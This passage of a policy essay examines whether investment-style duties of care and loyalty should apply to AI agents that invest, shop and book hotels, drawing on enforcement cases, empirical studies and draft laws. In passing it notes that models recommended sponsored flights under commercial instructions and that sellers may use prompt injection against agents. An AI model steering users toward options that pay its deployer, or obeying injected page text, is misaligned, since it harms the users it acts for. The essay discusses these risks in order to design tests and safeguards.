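| The written reasons were vague and generic | The reason still holds if a tester swaps in another fund's name |
| The firm's procedures largely copied an SEC guide | The system prompt tells the model to "act in the client's best interest" and stops there |

Western and the five representatives settled in July 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC (2024) announced that Western would give up $34,468 in commissions and fees and pay a $160,000 penalty, and that each representative would give up commissions and pay a $12,500 penalty. Western also paid $140,000 over a separate allegation of excessive trading, according to Stradley Ronon's *As Regulation Best Interest Enforcement Cases Accelerate, It's Time to Shift Strategy*.

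These sums would have done little for the customers. The five representatives had sold about $2.1 million of the bonds, and the commissions and fees that they and Western gave up came to roughly $100,000, or about 5% of that. Customers who wanted the rest of their money back had to seek it through arbitration, the courts or GWG's bankruptcy.

The settlement also left the SEC's reading of the care obligation untested at trial. The defendants had argued that the rule was too vague to give fair notice of what it required, and the judge refused the SEC's request to strike those defences. In *Lessons from the Wind-Up of the SEC's First Major 'Care Obligation'*, defence lawyer Warner (2024) expects other defendants to raise them again. A deployer shouldn't rely on winning that argument, but an auditor shouldn't treat everything in the complaint as settled law either.

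### What compliance reviews have found

The early cases mostly concerned paperwork. In 2021 the SEC brought actions against 21 advisers and six brokers for failing to give customers Form CRS on time, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The 27 firms paid a total of $910,092, an average of about $34,000. Late delivery is easy to prove from dates, but it doesn't show whether the advice was good.

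State examiners looked more closely at what brokers sold. In 2021 their association, the North American Securities Administrators Association, reported that many firms were still operating much as they had under the old suitability rule, particularly when selling complex and expensive products. Early examinations catch firms that are still adjusting. Examiners often choose firms because something looks wrong, so their findings are more useful for identifying common faults than for estimating how many firms have them.

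European supervisors found similar faults when they reviewed 245 firms' questions about sustainability. In both cases, firms had the required forms and procedures but did not always let the answers affect the sale.

### What advisers do when nobody is watching

A firm's own records are weak evidence of its conduct because the firm writes them. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar avoided this problem in *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012) by sending trained actors to financial advisers in the Boston area. The actors posed as ordinary clients with different portfolios. Some held funds that had recently done well, some held a lot of their employer's shares, and some already had a cheap, diversified set of index funds.

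A good adviser would have corrected the first two and left the third alone. Many advisers encouraged clients to chase recent returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a sensible portfolio. They tended to correct a client's mistake or go along with it depending on which could earn them money.

The study compares clients, not legal duties, so it can't show whether a stricter rule would have changed the advice. It also covers only first meetings in one city, before Regulation Best Interest existed. It still shows why a duty might be worth having, and why checking only recorded profiles would miss much of the problem.

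### The fall in sales of expensive annuities

Two studies of annuities come closer to testing the duties. A variable annuity is an insurance contract that holds investment funds and can later pay an income. Its charges are often high, and the insurer pays the broker a commission for selling it. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found that variable annuity sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

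After the US Department of Labor proposed a fiduciary standard for brokers who advise on retirement savings, quarterly sales of all variable annuities fell 19%, from $32 billion in early 2015 to $26 billion a year later, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. Sales of high-expense variable annuities fell 52%.

The department proposed the rule in April 2015 and finalised it in April 2016, so the fall came before anyone had a legal duty to comply. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018. The firms seem to have responded to the prospect of liability, though some were probably also rewriting their procedures in advance.

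A year-on-year comparison can also reflect other changes, such as the fall in share prices in early 2016. That fall might explain part of the overall decline in sales, but it explains less well why sales of expensive annuities dropped so much more than the market as a whole. The sales figures also don't show what the lost buyers did instead. Some may have bought a cheaper product and others nothing.

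### Comparing brokers across state borders

In a study whose final version appeared in *Econometrica* in 2025, Bhattacharya and colleagues used a cleaner comparison. Some state courts treat brokers as fiduciaries and others do not, so two brokers a few miles apart can sell the same annuity under different duties. The researchers obtained every deferred annuity contract that one large, unnamed financial company sold from 2013 to 2015, then focused on counties along state borders where the duty changed. This left 22,472 contracts and 3,936 advisers.

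Neighbouring counties can still differ in wealth or taste. The researchers allowed for this by using a second group of advisers, who were registered both as brokers and as investment advisers and therefore owed a federal fiduciary duty on either side. The estimate was the change for ordinary brokers at the border, minus the change for this group:

Effect of the duty = change for brokers − change for dually registered advisers

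The study measured quality by each contract's expected return after adjusting for risk, so a lucky year in the market did not make the advice look better. Under the duty, brokers sold contracts with expected returns 0.25 percentage points a year higher, compared with an average of about 2.8%. They sold fewer variable annuities, and those they sold offered more funds with better ratings.

For Ana's $16,000, a quarter of a point is worth $40 in the first year. If her money would otherwise grow 5% a year, the gain comes to about $630 over ten years. The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.11 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.47. The calculation also assumes that customers use their contracts in the best way. When the researchers allowed for a 1% yearly chance that a customer cashes in early and pays a penalty, the estimate fell only slightly,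 to 0.23.

The study covers one company's products, so it can't show whether clients received better advice about debts or about whether to buy an annuity at all. It also doesn't test Regulation Best Interest, which came later and sets a different standard. The same method would not work for that rule, because it applied to brokers in every state from the same day. Researchers could compare brokers with investment advisers before and after June 2020, but they would have to separate the rule's effect from the pandemic's.

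### Do the duties reduce access to advice?

Firms that oppose stricter duties argue that compliance costs will drive advisers out of business and leave small savers without help. The border study gives this objection some support. Fiduciary duty reduced the number of broker firms serving a county by about 16%. The total number of firms, including those with dual registration, fell by about 9%, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

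A loss of this size would matter most where people have few firms to choose from. Half of the border counties had four firms or fewer, and at least a quarter had no more than one. Some clients of the departing firms presumably moved to others, but the study counted only firms, so it can't show how many clients gave up on advice.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked whether the duty improved advice or merely pushed firms out. Better contracts became more common, which suggests that advisers changed what they sold. If the duty had only raised costs, some products would have disappeared from sale as firms left, but no better ones would have replaced them. In their model, higher fixed costs account for most of the departures, and firms facing only a higher cost of bad advice would usually improve the advice instead of leaving.

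The model also predicts that stricter duties would improve advice further and drive out more firms. Even under its least favourable assumptions, a stricter duty did more good than barring the firms known for poor advice, because barring them did not change how the others behaved. Similarly, if a regulator or an app store removed the five worst financial agents, the remaining agents would rank funds as before.

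The trade-off should be easier for software. If tests, records and legal advice cost a deployer $1 million a year, that is $2,000 per client with 500 clients, but $1 per client with a million. Asking Ana about her roof costs almost nothing once someone has written the question. Compliance costs therefore give large deployers less reason to turn away small savers, but they could still keep small deployers out and leave consumers with only a few big ones to choose from. A regulator could reduce that risk by publishing shared test cases, so that newcomers don't each have to build their own.

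A long questionnaire could drive users to an unregulated assistant. Applying similar duties to similar services is a better response to that risk than letting the regulated agent skip the question about large bills.

### Incentives, paperwork and what carries over to software

The annuity studies give better evidence for changing incentives than for requiring forms. Sales of expensive annuities fell before the Labor Department's rule had imposed any paperwork, and brokers near state borders sold better contracts in states where courts could hold them to a higher standard. According to the SEC, the forms at Western were mostly complete, but customers still bought a bond that was wrong for them.

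Paperwork and the threat of lawsuits can't be fully separated, though. A firm that fears a lawsuit keeps better records, and a customer without records has trouble winning one. The fixed costs in the border study would include insurance and training as well as forms. Paperwork probably helps when someone later uses it to hold the firm to account and does little if nobody reads it.

With AI agents, incentives act on the deployer's staff instead of on a human adviser. The staff respond to revenue and liability as other people do, so the finding that payments shape sales should carry over. The flight-booking experiments suggest that a model will often follow a commercial instruction if someone writes one.

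Liability could change advice faster when it comes from software than when it comes from brokers. Persuading several thousand brokers to sell cheaper annuities takes training, supervision and time, but a deployer that decides a fund is too risky to recommend can remove it for every client in one release. A company that expects the fines to be smaller than the revenue can also make its advice worse for every client just as quickly.

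The sizes of these effects are much less likely to carry over to AI agents. A duty on agents can't be expected to add 0.25 points to returns or remove 16% of deployers, because those figures come from commission-paid people who sold complicated insurance products. Human advisers indulge clients' mistakes, but whether agents do the same needs to be tested. A model may flatter a client for reasons unrelated to commission, in which case removing the commission would not fix the problem.

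The research methods apply to AI agents better than the numbers do. A tester can send an agent the Boston actors' portfolios thousands of times, cheaply and without hiring actors. If the agent is sold in several states, the tester can also run a cleaner border comparison by changing only the simulated client's address and keeping the client and the money the same. If Ana's agent recommended fund X where brokers owe a fiduciary duty and fund Y where they don't, that would show the deployer knew which fund was better for her.

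## Applying the duties to shopping, insurance and credit agents

In 2028 Ana will spend almost as much on her roof as she has set aside to invest. If a broker's agent recommended that she put $15,000 in a fund, the broker would have to learn her circumstances first, but it would have no such duty if the same agent chose her roofer and paid him $15,000. General consumer law would still apply, but it mostly stops companies from misleading her and doesn't require them to find out what she needs.

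Rules for insurance, annuities and credit fall between these two cases. Each set includes some of the investment duties but not others, which gives some idea of what could work for shopping.

### Insurance that meets the customer's "demands and needs"

Under the EU's Insurance Distribution Directive, an insurance seller must specify the customer's demands and needs before she buys, using information she provides. Any policy it proposes must be consistent with those demands and needs. If the seller also gives advice, it must explain why a particular policy would best meet them.

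Suppose Ana wants travel insurance and tells her agent that she has asthma and may have to cancel her trip. A policy that excludes asthma fails the test, however cheap it is. The agent doesn't need to know about her investments or her attitude to risk, so the profile is much shorter than the one for a fund. An auditor can compare her listed needs with the policy's exclusions. It is harder to deal with a need Ana never mentions because she doesn't know that policies exclude what she wants covered. The agent should therefore ask about the common exclusions one by one instead of asking her what cover she needs.

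The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive requires firms to base the level of detail they give on the complexity of the policy and the type of customer, so EU law already accepts that such a duty can vary with the product and the customer. The directive also covers comparison websites if the customer can conclude a contract through them, directly or indirectly, so an agent that ranks policies and buys one probably makes its deployer a distributor. For insurance that is also an investment, the directive adds suitability and appropriateness tests much like those in MiFID II.

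### Annuities in the United States

American states regulate annuity sales mostly by adopting a model regulation from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' association. The association added a best-interest standard in 2020, and almost every state has since adopted a version of it. Under the standard, a seller who recommends an annuity must act in the consumer's best interest, given what is known at the time, and may not put their own or the insurer's financial interest first.

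The required profile is at least as long as a broker's. It includes the consumer's debts, existing insurance, liquid net worth, intended use of the annuity and the source of the money. This makes sense because annuities are complicated and expensive to leave. If an agent put Ana's $15,000 for the roof into an annuity with a 7% surrender charge in the second year, she would pay

$15,000 × 7% = $1,050

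to withdraw it all for the roofer. When one annuity would replace another, the seller must also consider surrender charges and whether the consumer made another exchange in the past 60 months. That is a simple version of the check on a series of trades.

The model rule is weaker on conflicts. Its definition of a material conflict of interest excludes commissions, which are the main reason to worry about annuity sales. The seller must disclose the kinds of payment it receives, but has to estimate the amount only if the consumer asks. A deployer that used this definition to decide what goes in its register of payments would leave out the largest ones.

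### Affordability checks for credit

EU member states had to apply a new Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. It requires a lender to assess thoroughly, in the consumer's interest, whether she can repay. The lender may lend only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to meet her obligations. In the United States, federal rules require a credit card issuer to consider whether the customer can make the minimum payments.

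An affordability check is easy to program. Suppose an agent suggests that Ana borrow $15,000 for the roof over five years at 9% and leave her savings alone. She would pay about $311 a month. Her income equals her spending, so she has

$3,000 − $3,000 − $311 = −$311

left each month, and the loan fails. If she took home $4,000, it would pass. She would then pay about $3,680 in interest to avoid touching money she had saved for exactly this purpose. Affordability shows that she can repay a loan, and says nothing about whether she should take it.

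The EU directive closes part of this gap by requiring lenders and credit brokers that offer advice to learn the consumer's preferences and objectives and recommend credit that suits them. As with investments, a firm that chooses for a consumer has more extensive duties than one that only processes her choice.

The directive also limits the information a lender may obtain to what is necessary and proportionate to the loan, and excludes health data and anything from social networks. Most suitability rules only set a minimum for what the customer profile must contain. A rule for shopping agents would also need a maximum, because an agent can collect far more information than a purchase requires.

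| Rule | Facts the firm needs | What the product must satisfy | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU insurance | What the customer wants to cover | Consistent with her demands and needs | Wealth and risk tolerance, unless the policy is also an investment |
| US annuities | Nearly everything in an investment profile | Best interest at the time of the recommendation | Commissions as a "material conflict" |
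| EU credit | Income, spending and debts | Likely to be repaid | The choice of the best loan, unless the firm gives advice |

Under all three rules, the firm follows the same basic sequence of questioning the customer, comparing the product with the answers and refusing a mismatch. The firm must generally ask more when the wrong product could do the customer more harm. Both ideas can apply to products other than investments.

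### A hotel in New York

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) uses the request "book a good hotel in New York" to show how an agent could spend far more than its user expected. Suppose Ana sends that request because she is going to her niece's wedding in May and will stay three nights.

The agent first has to find out what would make a booking good for the user. It needs the dates, the address of the wedding, the most she will pay in total and how likely she is to cancel. She says her limit is $900 and there is about a one-in-five chance she won't get the time off work. The agent has no reason to ask about her savings or income, because it already has her spending limit. The deployer can write code that blocks any booking without dates, a location or a limit.

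Three hotels fit:

| Hotel | Total price | Cancellation | Walk to the wedding | Guest rating | Commission to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $540 | Free until two days before | 10 minutes | 8.6 | $27 |
| B | $495 | No refund | 10 minutes | 8.6 | $25 |
| C | $870 | Free until two days before | 15 minutes | 8.4 | $131 |

Hotel C is within Ana's limit, so an agent that checked only the limit could book it. But hotel A is cheaper, closer and better rated, and has the same cancellation terms. In decision theory, A dominates C, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A program can reject dominated options without weighting the criteria.

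Neither A nor B dominates the other. B saves $45, but Ana loses all $495 if she cancels. If *p* is the chance that she cancels, the two cost the same on average when

$540 × (1 − *p*) = $495

*p* ≈ 8.3%.

She put her chance at one in five, so A would cost her $432 on average and B would cost $495. The agent should recommend A but also mention B, because she may have been guessing.

The deployer earns almost five times as much from hotel C as from hotel A. The controls for fund Y apply here almost unchanged, and a tester can swap the commissions of A and C. This test matters at least as much for hotels as for funds, given how readily models recommended sponsored flights.

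A shopping agent that books hotels also has to read pages that anyone can write, whereas an investment agent can work from a vetted list of 40 funds. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that sellers may tailor their content to influence agents. Some may also use prompt injection, which is text written so that the model treats it as an instruction. It may be hard to distinguish persuading an agent from interfering with it. A deployer can at least extract prices and terms into fixed fields before the model compares them, and have code check the final price against the limit.

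How the agent gets consent can depend on the refund terms. If hotel A lets Ana cancel until two days before her stay, the agent could book it and then tell her, because she has until May to object. It should wait for her approval before booking hotel B. In both cases, its message should give the full price including taxes and fees, the cancellation deadline and the commission.

The record can be much shorter than the one for a fund purchase. It needs Ana's request, the criteria, the options with their prices that day, the commissions, her approval and the booking terms. The deployer also has little reason to keep it for six years, and could delete most of it once Ana is home and the time for disputes has passed.

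### Scaling the duties to the decision

To decide how careful an agent should be, the deployer should start with the most a user could lose if the agent chooses badly, after any refund, and then consider whether the user could spot a bad choice themselves. Price alone is a poor guide. Travel insurance might cost Ana $60, but if the policy excludes her asthma, she could face a hospital bill of many thousands of dollars.

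| Purchase | Most Ana could lose | Could she spot a bad choice? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher tablets, $12 | $12 | Yes | Buy within a monthly budget and log the order |
| Hotel A, $540 | Nothing until the deadline, then $540 | Mostly | Ask a few questions, compare, then book and tell her |
| Hotel B, $495 | $495 | Mostly | The same, but wait for approval |
| Travel insurance, $60 | A hospital bill | Probably not | Check her needs against the exclusions and wait for approval |
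| Roof, $15,000 | $15,000 or more | No | Obtain several quotes, check references, suggest a survey and never pay without approval |

A deployer could turn this into rules by setting two thresholds for potential loss. For Ana, it might apply the lightest treatment when she could lose no more than $30, and the fullest when she could lose more than $3,000, which is a month's spending. These figures are judgements, and she should be able to change them. A user's ability to spot a bad choice is harder to code, but the deployer can list categories that always get fuller treatment, such as insurance, credit, medical products and contracts longer than a year.

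Repeated small purchases need a running total for the same reason that small trades do. An unused subscription at $15 a month costs $180 a year, even though no single payment reaches the $30 threshold.

The duty of care should scale in this way because questions and comparisons take time, but the duty of loyalty doesn't need to. Keeping commissions out of the ranking code takes the deployer the same work for tablets as for a roof, and an agent that overcharges Ana by 50 cents on every order is still working against her. A light duty for small purchases should therefore mean fewer questions and approvals, with the same ban on favouring the deployer.

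### A duty of loyalty from Stanford

The duty of loyalty that Genasci Smith and colleagues want for developers and deployers would involve at least four obligations:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
2. Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. Use data from the agent only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
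4. Obtain the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions, or actions in sensitive fields such as finance.

The duty would apply only while an agent acts within the authority delegated to it. This limit is modeled on US workplace pension law, under which a company is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Congress would start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, where companies already balance duties to clients and shareholders.

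Booking hotel C would probably breach the second obligation, since Ana would pay $330 more for a slightly worse hotel. Genasci Smith and colleagues use a very similar booking to illustrate steering, but a law that began with healthcare and finance wouldn't cover it at first. The fourth obligation also needs some adjustment. If it required approval for every financial transaction, Ana would have to approve each $10 dividend her agent reinvests.

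They don't expect private lawsuits to enforce the duty, because users can't see this kind of steering and each loses little from it. They therefore also want digital identifiers that link each agent to the company responsible for it. Companies would have to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the bill in June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051. It was then before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

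The June draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to give users' agents access on fair terms. In return, companies that offer agents would have to register with the FTC and accept duties towards users. An agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with ordinary prudence, keep real-time records that she can request, and pass her authority to another company's agent only with her specific permission.

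Users could not waive the draft's duties. The Stanford proposal would let Ana agree to the sale of her booking data, while the draft would prohibit the sale even if she agreed. The ban would protect people who click "accept" without reading, but it would also stop someone who would knowingly trade her data for a cheaper agent.

Some of the wording needs work. The draft defines the agent as software and bans conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", but the $131 from hotel C goes to the company. A court might well read the ban as covering the company, and the ban on foreseeable harm could also apply, but an amendment would be safer. The duties apply to agents that users authorise to deal with large platforms, so an agent that traded only on Robinhood, which is well below the 50 million threshold, could fall outside the draft.

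The draft is stronger on enforcement. It would require the FTC to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, and the maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule is more than $50,000 per violation. A company that overcharged 10,000 people by a small amount could therefore face a far larger penalty than it gained from the overcharges. Actual fines would usually be much lower than the maximum.

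Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't specify when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss if the agent misreads an instruction. If Ana's agent misunderstood "good" and booked a $2,000 suite, the bill wouldn't determine whether she, the hotel or the deployer has to pay.

### The European Law Institute's model rules

Those questions get more attention in model rules that the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, adopted on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules have no legal force, but legislators can borrow from them. They separate the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier from her contracts with the businesses the assistant buys from.

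The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) sets out the main provisions. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to a contract before the assistant concludes it, or else let them opt out entirely. Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and require the supplier to warn users about trading partners it knows to be problematic. Article 22 limits when the law treats an assistant's action as the consumer's own. If the action is one nobody could reasonably expect, the consumer may not be bound by it.

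Article 22 would help Ana with the $2,000 suite, but the hotel may have turned away other guests for a booking that looked normal. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders and suggested that some of the liability rules could burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions may be too rigid. One answer is to let the hotel keep its money and make the deployer pay, since the deployer can test the agent and neither Ana nor the hotel can.

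The model rules would also forbid businesses to design their websites in ways likely to impair the assistant's work. The investment rules have no direct equivalent, because their drafters didn't expect a fund's web page to interfere with the work of an adviser reading it.

### The UK's use of existing consumer law

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) relies on existing consumer law. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaches consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

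One example in the guidance is a service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The results must match the customer's criteria, and the service must clearly disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. If the agent keeps recommending deals that don't match, the business must fix the problem quickly. These requirements cover much of what a suitability rule would require of a shopping agent, although the law behind them mainly prohibits unfair and misleading conduct.

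They don't require the agent to choose what is best for the user. If the deployer promised Ana the cheapest match and booked hotel C, it would have misled her. If it promised only "great hotels from our partners", disclosed the commission and described hotel C accurately, it might well comply.

The UK government's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which presents the CMA's research, warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It describes a hypothetical agent that manages someone's shopping, subscriptions and everyday finances. The suggested safeguards include disclosure of incentives, mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, strong audit logs and clear liability if the agent acts outside its instructions. But the CMA opposes "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation", which it thinks could hold back innovation and growth.

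### Industry's case against new rules

CCIA, a trade association whose members include developers of AI agents, makes a similar argument in its *Response to Call for Input*, a submission to the UK's digital regulators. It argues that regulators should first check whether existing rules already cover a problem. It proposes "legal continuity", under which using an agent does not change whether something is legal.

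CCIA also warns that repeated consent requests tire people out, and calls duties to deliver good outcomes for consumers "necessarily burdensome" and potentially disproportionate. It wants users who misuse an AI tool to be liable for the misuse, arguing that companies that fear hard-to-predict liability will also block legitimate uses.

The point about consent is right, and it is a good reason to let the agent buy dishwasher tablets without asking. The industry's argument from legal continuity is weaker than it looks. If Ana hired a human to book her hotel and he secretly took a commission from hotel C, he would breach his duty of loyalty under agency law. Software owes her no such duty, so replacing him with a software agent removes that protection. Continuity would be a better argument against the duty if the agent resembled a shop assistant, whom nobody expects to recommend a rival shop.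 The case for the duty therefore depends largely on whether the deployer offers to act for Ana or to sell to her.

### Is there a "best" hotel?

One objection to a best-interest duty for shopping is that it would be too vague to follow or enforce. Investment advice has at least some common measures, such as cost, risk and return. Choices of hotels, shoes and gifts depend on taste, and it is not a regulator's role to decide whether Ana should prefer a quiet room or a good breakfast.

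The objection would defeat a duty to find the single best product, but even the investment rules don't impose one. A workable duty would require the agent to follow the user's criteria, reject dominated options (those worse than another in some respect and better in none), and ignore the deployer's revenue when choosing. Auditors can test all three requirements without deciding which hotel is best.

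The test for dominated options has a gap. If hotel C had a rooftop bar, it would no longer be dominated, and a deployer could find some small advantage like this for almost any partner. To close the gap, the test should count only criteria that Ana stated before the search, and the agent should ask her before adding another. The commission swap is harder to evade because it doesn't depend on the hotels' features.

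### Users and shareholders

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen made the best-known case against treating technology companies as fiduciaries. They were responding to the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who wanted companies such as Facebook to owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Khan and Pozen argued that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders.

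The law professor Andrew Tuch disputes the legal part of this argument in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. He argues that under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors must pursue profit within the law. If the law gives a company duties to its users, the directors must ensure it meets them, and they can be liable if they deliberately break them for profit. He adds that the financial industry has long worked under similar duties, and that no court or regulator there has identified the conflict Khan and Pozen describe.

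Tuch is probably right about company law, and stockbrokers owned by shareholders are a good example. Khan and Pozen's economic argument is harder to answer. A company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little reason to put users first, whatever duty it owes them. The same is true of a free hotel agent funded by commissions. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties in Warner's bill to push companies towards subscriptions, flat fees or other funding that creates fewer conflicts. A $120-a-year agent with no reason to prefer hotel C would cost Ana less than the $330 she would lose on one bad booking, but many people won't pay for an agent when another looks free.

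Other parts of the critique apply less well to agents. In *Symposium*, a summary of their article, Khan and Pozen argue that Facebook gives users access to a network but doesn't exercise professional judgement for them, and that it doesn't need their personal data to provide that access. An agent that picks a hotel for someone does exercise judgement for that person and needs to know their dates and budget, so it is closer to a lawyer or stockbroker than Facebook was.

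They also feared that a fiduciary label would distract lawmakers from the market power of large platforms. Warner's bill partly addresses this concern by combining the duties with a right for rival agents to use those platforms. The Stanford proposal focuses more on loyalty and would leave most of the platforms' power intact.

### The burden on small companies

Fixed compliance costs burden small deployers more, and registration would add to those costs. The June draft even counts a person who runs an agent for herself as a provider, so Ana would have to register with the FTC before her own open-source agent could use a platform's official interface. The draft lets the FTC accept self-attestation, which would make registration easier, but exempting people who serve only themselves would be simpler.

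Warner predicts the opposite effect overall in his summary of the draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He expects start-ups to compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies because platforms could no longer shut out their agents. Whether this would outweigh the cost of the duties depends on rules that the FTC hasn't written. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that some prerequisites for the bill, including privacy and security protections, are not yet in place.

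The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* instead scales obligations to the size of the business. This helps newcomers, but a three-person company can lose all of Ana's $15,000, just as a large one can. Scaling obligations mainly by what the user could lose would be safer. A deployer that earns 2% makes 24 cents on a $12 order, which can't pay for any human review, but $300 on a $15,000 roof, which could pay for a careful check.

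### Profiles and privacy

A duty to know the client could give companies an excuse to watch everything she does. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe Amazon's shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, which combines a user's full shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend products. A company could claim that it needs almost any of this data to serve her better.

Data minimisation addresses most of this objection, because a shopping agent seldom needs a lasting profile. The hotel booking required four facts, and three of them had no use after the wedding. In the best design, the agent collects facts for each purchase and keeps only those Ana chooses to save, such as her asthma.

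Some conflict remains. An agent that knew about the roof, and not only Ana's limit, could warn her that a $900 hotel would leave her short. A monthly spending cap would give her much the same protection without giving the agent access to her bank account. A cap is less precise than a full profile, but it reveals far less if someone steals the agent's data.

### Could competition or disclosure do the job?

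If Ana could switch agents easily, a disloyal one might lose her business. The CMA's research therefore favours open technical standards and letting consumers move their data and preferences between agents. These measures would help even without a statutory duty of loyalty, because a user who can't take her history with her may stay with an agent she distrusts.

But the risk of losing users gives a provider reason to improve its agent only if users notice when the agent chooses badly. Competition could work well for dishwasher tablets, since Ana can see the price per tablet and buys them every few months. It works less well for hotels, since she never sees the ones the agent passed over. With a roof, she may not learn of a bad choice until it leaks, and she won't buy another for decades.

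Disclosure has the same weakness for hotels as for funds, because Ana wouldn't learn from a label on hotel C that hotel A exists. A side-by-side comparison would show her hotel A, provided the deployer must include the best rival and not just one that makes its partner look good.

Published test results could make competition more effective. A consumer group or regulator could send the same 1,000 shopping requests to every major agent, swap the commissions between products and report how often each agent's choice changed. Ana couldn't run this test herself, but she could use the results to choose an agent. Companies might then compete on loyalty to users for common purchases such as hotels, and regulators could concentrate on purchases where one mistake does serious damage.
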